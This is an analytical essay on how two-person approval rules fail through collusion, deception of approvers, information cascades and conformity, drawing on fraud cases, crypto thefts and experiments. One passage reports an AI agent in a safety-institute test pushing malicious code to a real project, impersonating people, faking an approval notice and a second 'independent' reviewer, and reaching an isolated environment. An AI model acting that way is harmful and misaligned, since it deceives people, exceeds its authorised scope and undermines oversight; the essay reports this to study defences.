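Monitoring can also discourage people from disclosing the information it depends on. When a missile officer sees a doctor about a trauma, the doctor has to tell the certifying official the diagnosis if it could affect the officer's reliability, so some officers will decide not to go. The military tries to reduce this deterrent. For example, a victim of sexual assault can report it confidentially, and if she needs time away from nuclear duty, the medical authority can recommend a suspension without revealing why.

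An approval rule depends on the same willingness to talk. Suppose the engineer begins to doubt that the caller with the court order was from the legal department. If she expects to be investigated for admitting that he may have fooled her, she will probably keep quiet, and her colleague will decide on the request without hearing the doubt that would have made him phone to check.

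## Collusion between the people meant to check each other

So far the engineer's colleague has been honest, if sometimes badly informed, but he could also agree to help her steal the design file. Collusion gives her problems she would not have if she could copy the file alone. She has to find someone willing, and asking the wrong person could end her career. They must agree on how to divide the money, and she has to trust him to do his part once he has it. Both must stay silent for years, even if they fall out.

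Sridhar Ramamoorti, an accounting professor, told a conference in New York that controls such as segregation of duties are useless once insiders collude, according to Risk.net's *OpRisk North America*. He is right that these controls fail at the moment of approval, since two willing people can satisfy any two-person rule. But such a rule is still very useful if it makes most would-be thieves give up before they find a partner.

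### How a bank paid for its chief executive's mansion

Between 1998 and 2000, Kennon Patterson, the chief executive of Community Bank in Alabama, arranged for the bank to pay the builders of his 17,000-square-foot mansion. *From One Big House to Another*, an article in The Banking Law Journal, describes how the scheme worked. Patterson appointed Larry Bishop to a new post, vice president of construction, and Bishop also ran the work at the mansion. Bishop chose the bank's contractors without asking for bids or signing contracts. When an invoice came in, he initialled it and assigned it to a bank project, and the accounts department paid it.

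Formally, one person approved each payment and others made it, but the accounts staff had nothing to compare an invoice with. Invoices typically contained a word or two, such as "Framing", and a round sum, usually $8,000 or $10,000.

Bishop found partners by looking for small, financially shaky firms that would soon depend on the bank. Morgan City Construction got 93 percent of its revenue from Community Bank, so its owners would have lost nearly all their business by exposing him. Its crews spent more than 61,000 hours on Patterson's property. Until questions arose, the firm billed Patterson only $47,500, of which he paid $10,000. Over the same period it billed the bank more than $3.1 million.

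The scheme came to light through Mike Alred, an area vice president and board member who was not part of it. He passed the site of a new branch on his way to the post office and hardly ever saw anyone working there, yet the bank's reports showed hundreds of thousands of dollars going to the contractors. He exchanged information with the chief financial officer and an outside director. In June 2000 he told the board that the bank had spent more than $700,000 on a site where nothing had been built above ground.

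Bishop and the contractors came to two board meetings and denied everything. All three directors who had raised the alarm lost their seats, and the bank fired the two who worked for it. Patterson, Bishop and the owners of the two complicit firms later went to prison. Alred could catch them because he had seen the site himself and did not have to rely on an invoice. But anyone in the accounts department who watched what happened to him would have learned how risky it could be to object.

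### What an employer has to pay for honesty

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), an early version of a model he published in 1986, the economist Jean Tirole asked when a supervisor will cover for the person he supervises. In one of his examples, a factory worker makes parts, and a supervisor tests a sample and reports how many are faulty. The employer cannot judge the parts herself, so she wants to cut the worker's pay when the report is bad. If the worker and supervisor cannot make private deals, she can get honest reports cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which gives him no reason to lie.

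Now suppose they can make private deals, and a bad report would cost the worker $1,000. He can offer the supervisor $100 to hide the faults, and both come out ahead. If the employer pays the supervisor a $400 bonus for a bad report, the worker has to offer more than $400, which he can still afford. Write G for what the worker gains from a false report and B for the bonus the supervisor gives up by making one. Any bribe between B and G suits them both, so they have a deal to make whenever

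G > B

To prevent it, the employer has to pay at least $1,000 for a bad report, as much as the worker would lose.

The employer may be able to deter collusion with a smaller bonus for the supervisor, because side payments can lose value between the worker and the supervisor. Tirole thought most of these payments would not be in money. A favour that costs the worker $1,000 may be worth only $600 to the supervisor, so a $600 bonus is enough to match it. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) argues that such losses depend on the stakes and on the colluders' attitudes to risk.

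But in Tirole's bleakest example, where the employer sees only whether the parts arrive, no bonus works. If the two men agree before the inspection to pool their pay, the worker's penalty and the supervisor's bonus cancel out, so the worker has no reason to take care. Supervision becomes useful again if the employer later learns something about quality, perhaps from customers' complaints, and ties the supervisor's pay to it.

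*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended the model to a supervisor who takes money to stop monitoring. This may be harder to prove than a false report, since a supervisor who never looked can truthfully say he saw nothing wrong.

For theft, the risk of getting caught has much the same effect as the bonus. Suppose a bank clerk and her checker would each lose the equivalent of $500,000 if caught, and each puts the chance of that at 40 percent. Neither will then take part for less than $200,000. The clerk would attempt a $300,000 fraud alone, but the two of them would not attempt it together, because they would need at least $400,000 between them. They would attempt a $4 million fraud, which is enough to pay twenty people $200,000 each. Adding a third approver to very large wires therefore does little to make stealing them unprofitable, and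 helps mainly because one more person might refuse.

Tirole also argued that long relationships make side deals easier to enforce, which is one reason organizations move staff around. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in two French organizations mostly sided with their workers and told management little about their shops.

Attackers who coerce insiders don't have to bribe them. The gang that robbed Northern Bank threatened both keyholders' families, so it did not have to offer either keyholder a share, and no bonus for honesty could have outweighed the threat. The keyholders also did not have to recruit or trust each other.

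### Losses by number of perpetrators

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated in which people stole from or otherwise cheated their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Losses rise steeply with the number of people involved:

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | 25th percentile | Median loss | 75th percentile |
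|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

ACFE thinks this is probably partly because colluders can get around controls more easily. That may well be true, but the same pattern could appear even if collusion didn't increase losses. Some large frauds need several people from the start. Executives can recruit subordinates more easily than a clerk can recruit her boss, and they also have access to more money. The median loss was $475,000 for frauds by owners or executives and about $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. Investigators probably also look harder for accomplices when more money is missing, so some small frauds by two people may be recorded as the work of one.

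Approval rules could also produce part of the gap. If a company requires a second signature above $10,000, a thief working alone will tend to steal smaller amounts, and the large thefts that remain will mostly involve two people. The rule would then widen the gap in the table by preventing large thefts by people working alone.

The figures also don't show how often a second approver deters fraud, because they leave out clerks who wanted to steal but could not find a partner. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds in the survey, and more than half of those tips came from employees. This suggests that fraud is hard to keep secret, but the survey leaves out pairs who were never caught.

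### Lying with a partner

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to work alone or in pairs. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had player A roll a die in private and report the number. Player B saw the report, rolled privately and reported a number too. If the two reports matched, each player earned that many euros, so two reported sixes earned them €6 each. Otherwise neither earned anything. Twenty pairs in Germany played twenty rounds each.

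Honest pairs would match in one round out of six (16.7 percent), but these pairs reported a match in 81.5 percent of rounds. People who played both roles alone reported a match in 55 percent of rounds, so they lied too, but less than the pairs did.

Half of the B players claimed a match in all twenty rounds, which honest rolling would almost never produce. In five pairs, A claimed a six every time, and all five of their partners claimed twenty matches. Only 5 of the other 15 B players did. Weisel and Shalvi think the B players took A's blatant lying as an invitation to lie too.

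In another version, B earned €1 per round whatever he reported, like a checker on a salary. Matches fell by about half, to about 42 percent of rounds, but this was still more than twice the honest rate, even though B gained nothing by lying. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) suggest that people may justify cheating as benefiting their partner and discount the harm to others further away.

Weisel and Shalvi found much the same in a second experiment in Britain, where doubling the payoffs made no difference. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues stressed the importance of context in their 2017 replication, *The collaborative roots of corruption?* In *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), Leib, Köbis and colleagues pooled 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants. Unlike in the British experiment, participants were more dishonest when incentives were higher. They were also more dishonest in laboratories than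 in the field, and when no third party suffered.

The die game probably exaggerates how readily colleagues would cheat at work, because it took place in a laboratory and the lies cost only the researchers money. Also, Player B's job was to produce a match, and nobody had asked him to check A.

### Two officials and one bribe

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested something closer to an approval rule. The four-eyes principle requires two people to make a decision. In the experiment, which had 192 participants, a player in the role of briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could refuse the bribe. If she accepted it, she could do the briber a favour that gained him 16 units, cost her 4 and cost the public 24, or she could keep the money and do nothing, so the briber had to trust her. Other participants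 or a donation to Doctors without Borders stood in for the public. The same people played together for ten rounds.

With one official, 25 percent of possible deals succeeded. In other sessions, two officials decided together and either could block the deal. In those sessions, 47 percent succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42 percent when they had to share it. If each official had agreed a quarter of the time, independently of her partner, about 6 percent would have succeeded.

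The two officials first voted separately on whether to do the favour. If they disagreed, they saw each other's votes and voted again, and if that failed they could exchange messages for a minute. Continued disagreement blocked the deal, so either official could veto it. Yet when the first votes differed, the official who opposed the favour usually gave in, and the deal went through 73 percent of the time with full bribes and 53 percent of the time with shared ones.

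Their messages suggest why. Of 132 statements, about 56 percent dealt with how to get the most out of the briber over the coming rounds, and only 12 percent mentioned harm to others. Pairs also rewarded large bribes more reliably than single officials did, which encouraged more large bribes.

Other experiments on the four eyes principle have had mixed results. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, Horten counts two that found more corruption under the rule, including Schikora's, and one that found less. The study that found less, *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), put the second person on the briber's side. This had no effect when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. So a second person does not generally make corruption worse, but an employer cannot assume that two officials will be harder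 to bribe than one.

### Deterrent or accomplice

Schikora's officials also did not have to propose the collusion to each other, which is the most dangerous step. The briber made his offer to both of them at once, and neither could report the other. The bank clerk has to approach her checker herself. She stands to lose $500,000 if he reports her, so if half of her colleagues would do so, asking one at random gives her an expected loss of $250,000 before she has stolen anything. A second approver deters best when the clerk cannot choose him and he can report her without losing his own job.

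The engineer may be able to test her colleague without saying anything incriminating. In one of Weisel and Shalvi's pairs, A reported a four for the sixth time running and B answered with a six, apparently to suggest that they could both earn more. The engineer might similarly ask her colleague to approve a harmless request without reading it. She can say she was in a hurry if he objects. If he agrees, she has learned that he bends rules, and he has done something he would rather not explain. Managers who tolerate such shortcuts make it safer to recruit a colleague this way.

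Leib recommends acting on early signs of dishonesty because dishonesty spreads within groups. She also suggests forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in the wrongdoing, which would give colluders a reason to distrust each other. Lambsdorff is more sceptical. In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, he lists leniency among the anti-corruption measures that critics consider costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

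The checker is more likely to become an accomplice if he profits when the request goes through. A bank that gives him a bonus based on the number of loans it makes puts him in the position of player B in the main die game. A checker on a fixed salary has less reason to go along, though he may still do it as a favour.

A salary does much less to deter an engineer who has come to believe that the public needs to see the design. If her colleague comes to agree with her, they don't have to split the gains as thieves would, because releasing the design gives each of them everything they want. She also doesn't have to worry that he will take his share and do nothing. They may find it harder to keep quiet afterwards, though, since they will think they did the right thing.

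## Deceiving several approvers at once

An outsider who misleads all the approvers does not need them to collude, because each one thinks the request is proper. At Citibank, three people approved the Revlon payment because they happened to share a false belief about the software. An attacker can create a shared false belief deliberately if the approvers all defer to the same boss, read the same screen or listen to invented colleagues.

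### The chief executive's wires at Heartland

Heartland Tri-State Bank was based in Elkhart, Kansas, a town of about 2,000 people, and lent mainly to farmers. In March 2023 it had about $139 million in assets and plenty of capital. Its chief executive, Shan Hanes, had worked for the bank and its predecessor for about 30 years. He was one of the bank's larger shareholders and a leading figure in the town.

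The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Heartland Tri-State Bank* (2024) reports that by January 2023 Hanes was making small cryptocurrency transactions through another bank, some apparently with his own money. The sums grew over the following months. This fits a scam that the US Treasury calls "pig butchering". Criminals befriend a victim, steer him to an investment site they control, and show him invented profits so that he deposits more.

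Between 30 May and 7 July, Hanes had his staff wire about $47.1 million of the bank's money, in ten transfers, to a cryptocurrency wallet in his own name. He then passed the money to accounts that the scammers appear to have controlled. The wires ranged from $1.4 million to $10.3 million, whereas in April 2022, a month examiners had reviewed, Heartland sent only one wire above $1 million. The requests listed a cryptocurrency platform as the recipient, which was odd for a farm lender, and the bank had to borrow heavily to fund them.

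Heartland's wire system had a built-in daily limit of $5 million per sender, but three of the first seven wires exceeded it. On 24 June the board approved a policy that cut the limit to $3 million and required more than one employee to complete a wire and an officer to approve it. The last three wires all exceeded the new limit, by up to $5 million. The chief financial officer and other employees approved Hanes's wires anyway.

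The inspector general concluded that staff followed the bank's dual control requirement but not its limits. The bank put that requirement in writing only after seven of the wires, although examiners had credited Heartland with dual controls in earlier years. A second approver added little because everyone who approved the wires worked for the man who wanted them. The review suggests that his position and reputation made them reluctant to ask questions.

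It is less clear what the staff believed. They may have assumed Hanes had a good reason, or they may have had doubts and kept quiet. One person told the inspector general that when a dominant official abuses his position at a bank, most employees involved say they were following his orders. Either way, the scammers had to deceive only Hanes, because his authority was enough to get the other employees at Heartland to go along.

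The chief financial officer, who approved the wires, was also the compliance officer responsible for reporting suspicious transactions. Separation of duties should prevent one person from doing both. The officer raised the alarm on 21 July, two weeks after the last wire. Regulators were on site four days later and closed the bank that week, at an estimated cost of $54 million to the federal deposit insurance fund. Hanes pleaded guilty to embezzlement and was sentenced to 293 months, according to Reg Report's *Ex-CEO of failed Kansas bank prohibited from financial institutions after cryptocurrency scheme* (2024).

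The Federal Reserve OIG thinks the board might have prevented the losses if every exception to the wire limits had needed the board's approval. The nine directors, six of whom came from outside the bank, would then have voted on six of the ten wires. They were mostly farmers and local business owners, and Hanes might have persuaded them. But he would have had to explain why a farm bank was sending millions of dollars to a cryptocurrency platform. The payment system would also have had to hold each wire until the directors voted, since staff had already let three wires exceed a limit built into the system.

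A board vote would have covered only wires above the limit. For the other four wires, an uneasy employee needed a way to reach the outside directors without going through Hanes. Regulators acted within days once somebody called them, so an employee with a direct line to someone who had power over the chief executive could have saved much of the money by using it in early June.

### Banco Noroeste's airport contract

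In the 1990s, fraudsters deceived Nelson Sakaguchi, a senior officer of the Brazilian bank Banco Noroeste, for nearly three years. According to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case record, *Chief Emmanuel Nwude & 6 Ors*, Sakaguchi got a letter in March 1995 from someone who claimed to be a senior official in Nigeria's aviation ministry. The writer wanted to move $39 million out of Nigeria under a contract for Abuja's airport and offered Sakaguchi 40 percent. Sakaguchi met supposed officials in London, where they signed contract documents that carried the Nigerian government's name and logo.

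The fraudsters then asked for payments to cover taxes, and kept raising the sum they promised in return. The criminal charges list a payment of $93,500 in May 1995 and two of about $5 million each on one day in January 1998. Altogether Sakaguchi sent more than $190 million from the bank's branch in the Cayman Islands. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Advance Fees Fraud (419)* gives the alleged loss as $181.6 million. A court in Lagos convicted the fraudsters in 2005.

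Like Hanes, Sakaguchi had the authority to move his bank's money, and outsiders had deceived him about where it was going. His case is weaker evidence about dual control, because UNODC mentions no second approver at Banco Noroeste, but it does show how long such a fraud can last. The fraudsters had impersonated the governor of Nigeria's central bank and his deputy. A colleague could have exposed the scheme by contacting the real governor's office, but would have needed a duty to confirm the contract independently and contact details that did not come from Sakaguchi.

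### One altered web page at Bybit

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its customers' money in a cold wallet, which stays disconnected from the internet. A transfer out of it needed signatures from three people, none of whom had to defer to a boss. Multi-signature wallets like this one enforce a k-of-n threshold in software.

On the night of 21 February 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve a routine transfer. Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report, describes how they used a free tool from Safe. Hackers had already broken into a Safe developer's computer and tampered with the tool's web page. The page worked normally until Bybit's signers were about to approve a transfer from the cold wallet. Then it displayed the transfer they expected but gave them a different instruction to sign, which gave the hackers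 control of the wallet.

Zhou signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that the web address was genuine and the page displayed the correct details. He had not checked the details on his hardware wallet, a small separate device that holds the signing key. About half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to tell him that all the ether, the currency in the wallet, was gone. The hackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, had taken about $1.5 billion.

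Bybit required several people to sign, and all the signatures were genuine, so the threshold rule worked as designed. But the signers all relied on the same page to see what they were signing. Requiring ten signatures would hardly have helped if all ten people had trusted that page.

The hardware wallet could have served as an independent display. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the theft in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* and say that a device showing the instruction itself can protect a signer even if hackers fully control his laptop. But he has to understand what it shows. Much of what a signer would have seen was hard-to-read code, and the false instruction looked much like the real one. Bybit had also approved a similar, legitimate transaction in January. Telling the executives to look more carefully might therefore have failed.

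Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet that can make only the kinds of transfer Bybit needed, so that the device can describe each one in plain terms. They also suggest a separate service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. If one rule had allowed the cold wallet only to send money to Bybit's own addresses, the service should have rejected an instruction to change who controlled the wallet. However, the hackers submitted the signatures to the blockchain (the public ledger that records transactions) themselves, so the service would have worked only if the wallet refused any transaction the service had not cleared, or if the service could raise the alarm before the last person signed.

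Bybit already had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point explains in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* (Communications of the ACM) that such systems look for unusual transaction patterns and struggle when an attacker gets in by deception and the transactions look normal. A check on the contents of the instruction would not have depended on whether the transfer looked routine.

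### Similar thefts before and after

The security firm Blockaid, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Crypto Exchange Hack Analysis* (2025), compared the Bybit theft with earlier ones at WazirX and Radiant Capital, where altered software also led people to approve transfers they did not intend. Blockaid sells security services, so it has an interest in finding a pattern, but the resemblance seems real.

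In April 2026, attackers took about $280 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. A five-person "security council" controlled the platform, and any two members could approve a change. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, the attackers used social engineering to get two members to sign away control without realizing it. Early reports were less sure. Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) described the social engineering explanation as speculation, and Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (2026) said it "wasn't exactly the case".

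The sources agree that the members signed in advance. Solana transactions normally expire after about 90 seconds, but an optional feature keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. Fortune reports that the attackers waited weeks before using the approvals. If the approvals had expired normally, the attackers would have had to get and use both signatures within about 90 seconds.

Binance lost about $6.3 billion in October 2026, far more than Bybit had lost, but the method was different. By Binance's own account, reported in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the hackers took over engineers' computers and launched the theft from one wallet developer's machine with credentials stolen from another. An accurate display would not have stopped them, because they did not need anyone to approve a misleading transfer.

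The hackers needed to deceive an engineer. In September, a Binance engineer who wanted a new job interviewed with a fictitious company and met its supposed chief executive online. The engineer then downloaded code that gave the hackers a way in.

### Invented colleagues

Fake people can also create the appearance of agreement. Suppose the engineer with the design file joins a video call with the head of the design office, a company lawyer and a colleague, who all tell her to make the copy. If an attacker has faked all three, she is the only person who has considered the request. But she will think four people decided together, and she may tell the next approver so.

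In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar on the maintainers of an open-source software project, who approve changes to its code. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the agent with a cybersecurity challenge. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) published extracts from AISI's technical report that describe the sequence of events.

The agent found a real project on GitHub and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. It opened an account and proposed a change containing malicious code, which it presented as a fix for a crash. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names and left a false notice for other AI agents that the change had already been approved.

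Then someone warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this from its first account, then posed as another person on a second account and claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to the report's summary of the model's reasoning, the agent planned to post the second message a few minutes after the first so that they would look independent. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

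A human maintainer refused the change. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A suspicious member of the public had taken the precaution of opening the agent's malicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

The test included 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the test's scope on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, so the share of runs with such actions, about 8 percent, is not an estimate of how often an agent will try to deceive an approver.

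The conditions were also unusually permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the challenge had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it within them. Nobody was monitoring the runs in real time. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

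AISI cautions that it saw few such events and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent realized the people were real, or whether it thought they were part of a fictional exercise. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* drew different lessons. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thought that talk of AI "going rogue" hid the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo Research, was more worried because agents from several developers had taken routes their operators had not authorized.

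Mitchell's point is a good reason not to infer too much about how these models behave in ordinary use, but it is less reassuring for an approver. The maintainer had to deal with the same malicious code and false endorsement however the agent interpreted the situation, and someone who wanted to attack the project could deliberately give an agent that task.

Requiring verified identities would have made the second account much less useful. Under SLSA's two-person rule, for example, an endorsement from an unknown account does not count as an approval. A system that records approvals itself would also have shown that the notice was false. But open-source projects depend on help from strangers, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a stranger's comment can still persuade a maintainer even if it does not count as a vote. The maintainers also had to review the code, since someone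 with a verified identity can propose malware too.

A company can check identities more easily because it already knows its staff. The engineer on the video call can hang up and phone the head of the design office on the number in the company directory. If the real head knows nothing about the meeting, the engineer does not need to call the other two.

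## Conformity and cascades in committees and boards

Heartland's nine directors never voted on Hanes's wires, but a unanimous vote in favour could have been weaker evidence that the wires were sound than it looked. If the directors had spoken in turn, and everyone from the third onwards had agreed because the first two did, the nine votes would have reflected the judgement of at most two people.

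### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a cascade, in which later people follow earlier ones and disregard their own evidence, can form even when everyone reasons well. In the model, people decide one at a time. Each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people decided, but not why. Nobody wants to please anyone or fears punishment.

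Suppose a board votes on payment requests, half of which are sound, and approving a bad request does as much harm as refusing a good one. Every director looks into each request privately and gets the right impression two times in three. A director who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Now a bad request arrives. The first director has only her own impression, so she wrongly approves one time in three. The second can work out her impression from her vote. If his own agrees with it, he votes the same way. If the two conflict, they cancel out and he tosses the coin. That leaves three possibilities:

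- Both refuse, with probability 5/9. Either both have the right impression (4/9), or only the first does and the coin makes the second follow her (1/9).
- Both approve, with probability 2/9. Either both have the wrong impression (1/9), or only the first does and the coin makes the second follow her (1/9).
- They split, with probability 2/9.

If the first two directors approve, the third has to weigh their votes against her own impression. Two approvals have a probability of 5/9 when a request is sound and 2/9 when it is bad, so the odds are 5 to 2 that this one is sound. An unfavourable impression halves the odds to 5 to 4, so she should still approve. Since she would approve whatever her own impression, the fourth director learns nothing from her vote. He and every director after him are therefore in the same position she was, and should also approve whatever their own impressions.

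If the first two split, their votes cancel out and the next two start afresh. The chance that the board ends up in a wrong cascade is therefore

(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7 ≈ 29%

If nine directors vote in turn and each sees the earlier votes, the majority will be wrong about 29 percent of the time, only slightly less often than the 33 percent for one director deciding alone. If all nine voted on their own impressions without seeing anyone else's vote, the majority would be wrong only about 14 percent of the time. Adding directors would lower that 14 percent further, but the error rate for voting in turn would stay at about 29 percent.

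The damage is worse under a rule that requires three approvals. Three people who judge a bad request independently will all approve it about 4 percent of the time. If they see each other's decisions and reason like the directors, the third always approves once the first two have, and the request passes 22 percent of the time. Requiring ten approvals would not lower that rate. An approval screen that lists everyone who has already signed creates much the same conditions.

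Cascades are also fragile, because little evidence supports them. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can lead the next person to use her own evidence instead of following the others. In one of their examples, private evidence is right 75 percent of the time, and a queue of 1,000 people settles on the right answer 81 percent of the time. With an average of ten public signals along the way, that rises to 98 percent. An approver who phones the legal department and tells everyone the answer may therefore undo a long run of mistaken approvals, but a manipulator could also undo a run of correct refusals with one forged document.

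Laboratory evidence for the model is mixed. Anderson and Holt (1997) reported that their experiment supported it very well. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people weigh evidence as the model assumes and found little sign that they do. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better. A board would benefit if its directors did the same, because each vote would keep adding information, but this may be harder when the chief executive speaks first than it is in a laboratory game.

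### Persuading one respected speaker

In the model, even a small difference in reliability can let the first speaker decide the outcome. Suppose the chair speaks first, and everyone knows that she is right 70 percent of the time and the others 67 percent. A second director who disagrees with her defers instead of tossing a coin, because her evidence is slightly better than his, and everyone after him defers too. If she were slightly less reliable than the others, the second director would vote on his own impression, and the later directors would have more information.

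Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore advised reformers with a good cause, such as better sanitation in a village, to concentrate on persuading the leader. Their advice assumes that the villagers decide in order of how well informed they are, starting with the leader, and do not know that anyone has persuaded the leader.

A manipulator gains more by persuading a director whom the others follow. Suppose nine directors vote independently, the majority decides, and each has a one-in-three chance of approving a bad request. Winning over one director raises the chance that the request passes from 14 to 26 percent. If the other eight defer to the chair, winning her over guarantees that it passes. The chair may sincerely believe the request is sound, so directors who consider only whether she is honest can judge her correctly and still approve a bad request.

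Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledged that it is often unrealistic to assume the first speaker decides everything, and that in a more general model she would have disproportionate influence instead. They also noted that a well-informed person who decides late can break a wrong cascade, so it may be better for the best-informed people to go last. They found it hard to see how that order would arise spontaneously, but a board could adopt it as a rule. Such a rule would not have helped much at Heartland, because Hanes had requested the wires himself and everyone knew what he wanted.

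### Going along with a wrong answer

In the cascade model, people follow others because they learn something from them. But people also go along with a group on questions they could easily answer alone. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. In each session, everyone in the room except one participant was working for Asch, and in some rounds they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. The 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8 percent of those rounds.

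Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's conformity experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each participant sat with five confederates, who answered wrongly in six of the ten rounds. Participants were wrong in 33 percent of those six rounds, with a range of 10 to 47 percent depending on the round. They were almost never wrong when the group was right.

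Some participants earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate fell to 25 percent. It is unclear whether larger rewards would help more. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader describe, payment reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones, although the sample was small. Judging whether a court order is genuine is probably closer to a hard task, so an approver may rely on her colleagues more when she knows the stakes are high.

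Franzen and Mader also asked political questions. 72 percent of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29 percent when the confederates said they should not. Across five questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. The participants were students who did not know the confederates, and they may never have thought much about the questions. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, mention other reasons for caution, including mixed results when researchers replaced the lines with something more ambiguous.

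An attacker who fakes three colleagues on a video call puts the engineer in much the same position as Asch's participants, except that she can check with someone outside the call.

### Facts that only one member knows

A committee can unanimously reach a wrong answer even if no member influences another. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. Each person therefore sees more evidence against the suspect than for him and votes guilty, even though together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

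Researchers call this a hidden profile. Independent votes, which work well in the cascade model, would convict him unanimously. The three have to talk before they vote, but talking often fails because people are more likely to mention and repeat what everyone already knows, as *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* explains. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012 and found, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided this way than when every member had all of it. Larger groups tended to talk longer but spent more of the discussion on shared facts.

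Those researchers deliberately chose shared facts that would mislead the group, so the figure does not show how often real boards go wrong. But a manipulator can arrange the facts the same way. If he sends a forged court order to three approvers, they all share a reason to say yes. One may know that the judge named on it has retired, another that the company settled the case last spring, and a third that the file has nothing to do with the dispute. Each might dismiss a single oddity, but they would probably refuse if they heard all three.

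The psychologist Irving Janis put more of the blame on the group itself. In his theory of groupthink, members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. His best-known example was the Kennedy administration's decision to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, where Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, had opposed the plan in writing but said little against it in the meetings, so the others could easily have thought that the group agreed.

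Janis described a recognizable danger, but experiments only weakly support his theory as a whole. The participants in Bern conformed without belonging to a close-knit group, although a Bosnian experiment listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* found more conformity when the majority came from the participant's own group. A simpler explanation for the Bay of Pigs is that Kennedy's advisers relied heavily on the CIA's assessment of its own plan. More open disagreement among them would have helped only if somebody had checked that assessment.

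### Voting order on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts, usually about eleven people, for advice on difficult decisions about medicines. Members used to vote aloud one after another. Since 30 July 2007 they have voted at the same time, first by raising their hands and later by machine, and explained their votes afterwards. The official reason for the change was concern that early votes influenced later ones, according to Urfalino and Costa (2010) in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s' Advisory Committees*. Of the 38 votes they examined from before the change, 17 were unanimous.

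*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compared 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 percent to 26 percent after the change. Despite this drop, Newham and Midjord (2019) estimate in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* that it was fairly uncommon for later voters to copy earlier ones. In their statistical model, about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but only about 9 percent of sequential votes were herding. Presumably the earlier votes often agreed with the expert's own view, or were too divided to change it. These figures depend on the model because nobody can observe a private assessment directly.

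Judging by the transcripts, the discussions also changed after 2007. Members covered a wider range of topics, asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. When the researchers controlled for the wider discussion, the direct effect of the voting method on unanimity was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. The researchers think members had more reason to question each other because they could no longer hear others' votes and reasons before voting. If so, simultaneous voting helps with hidden profiles as well as cascades.

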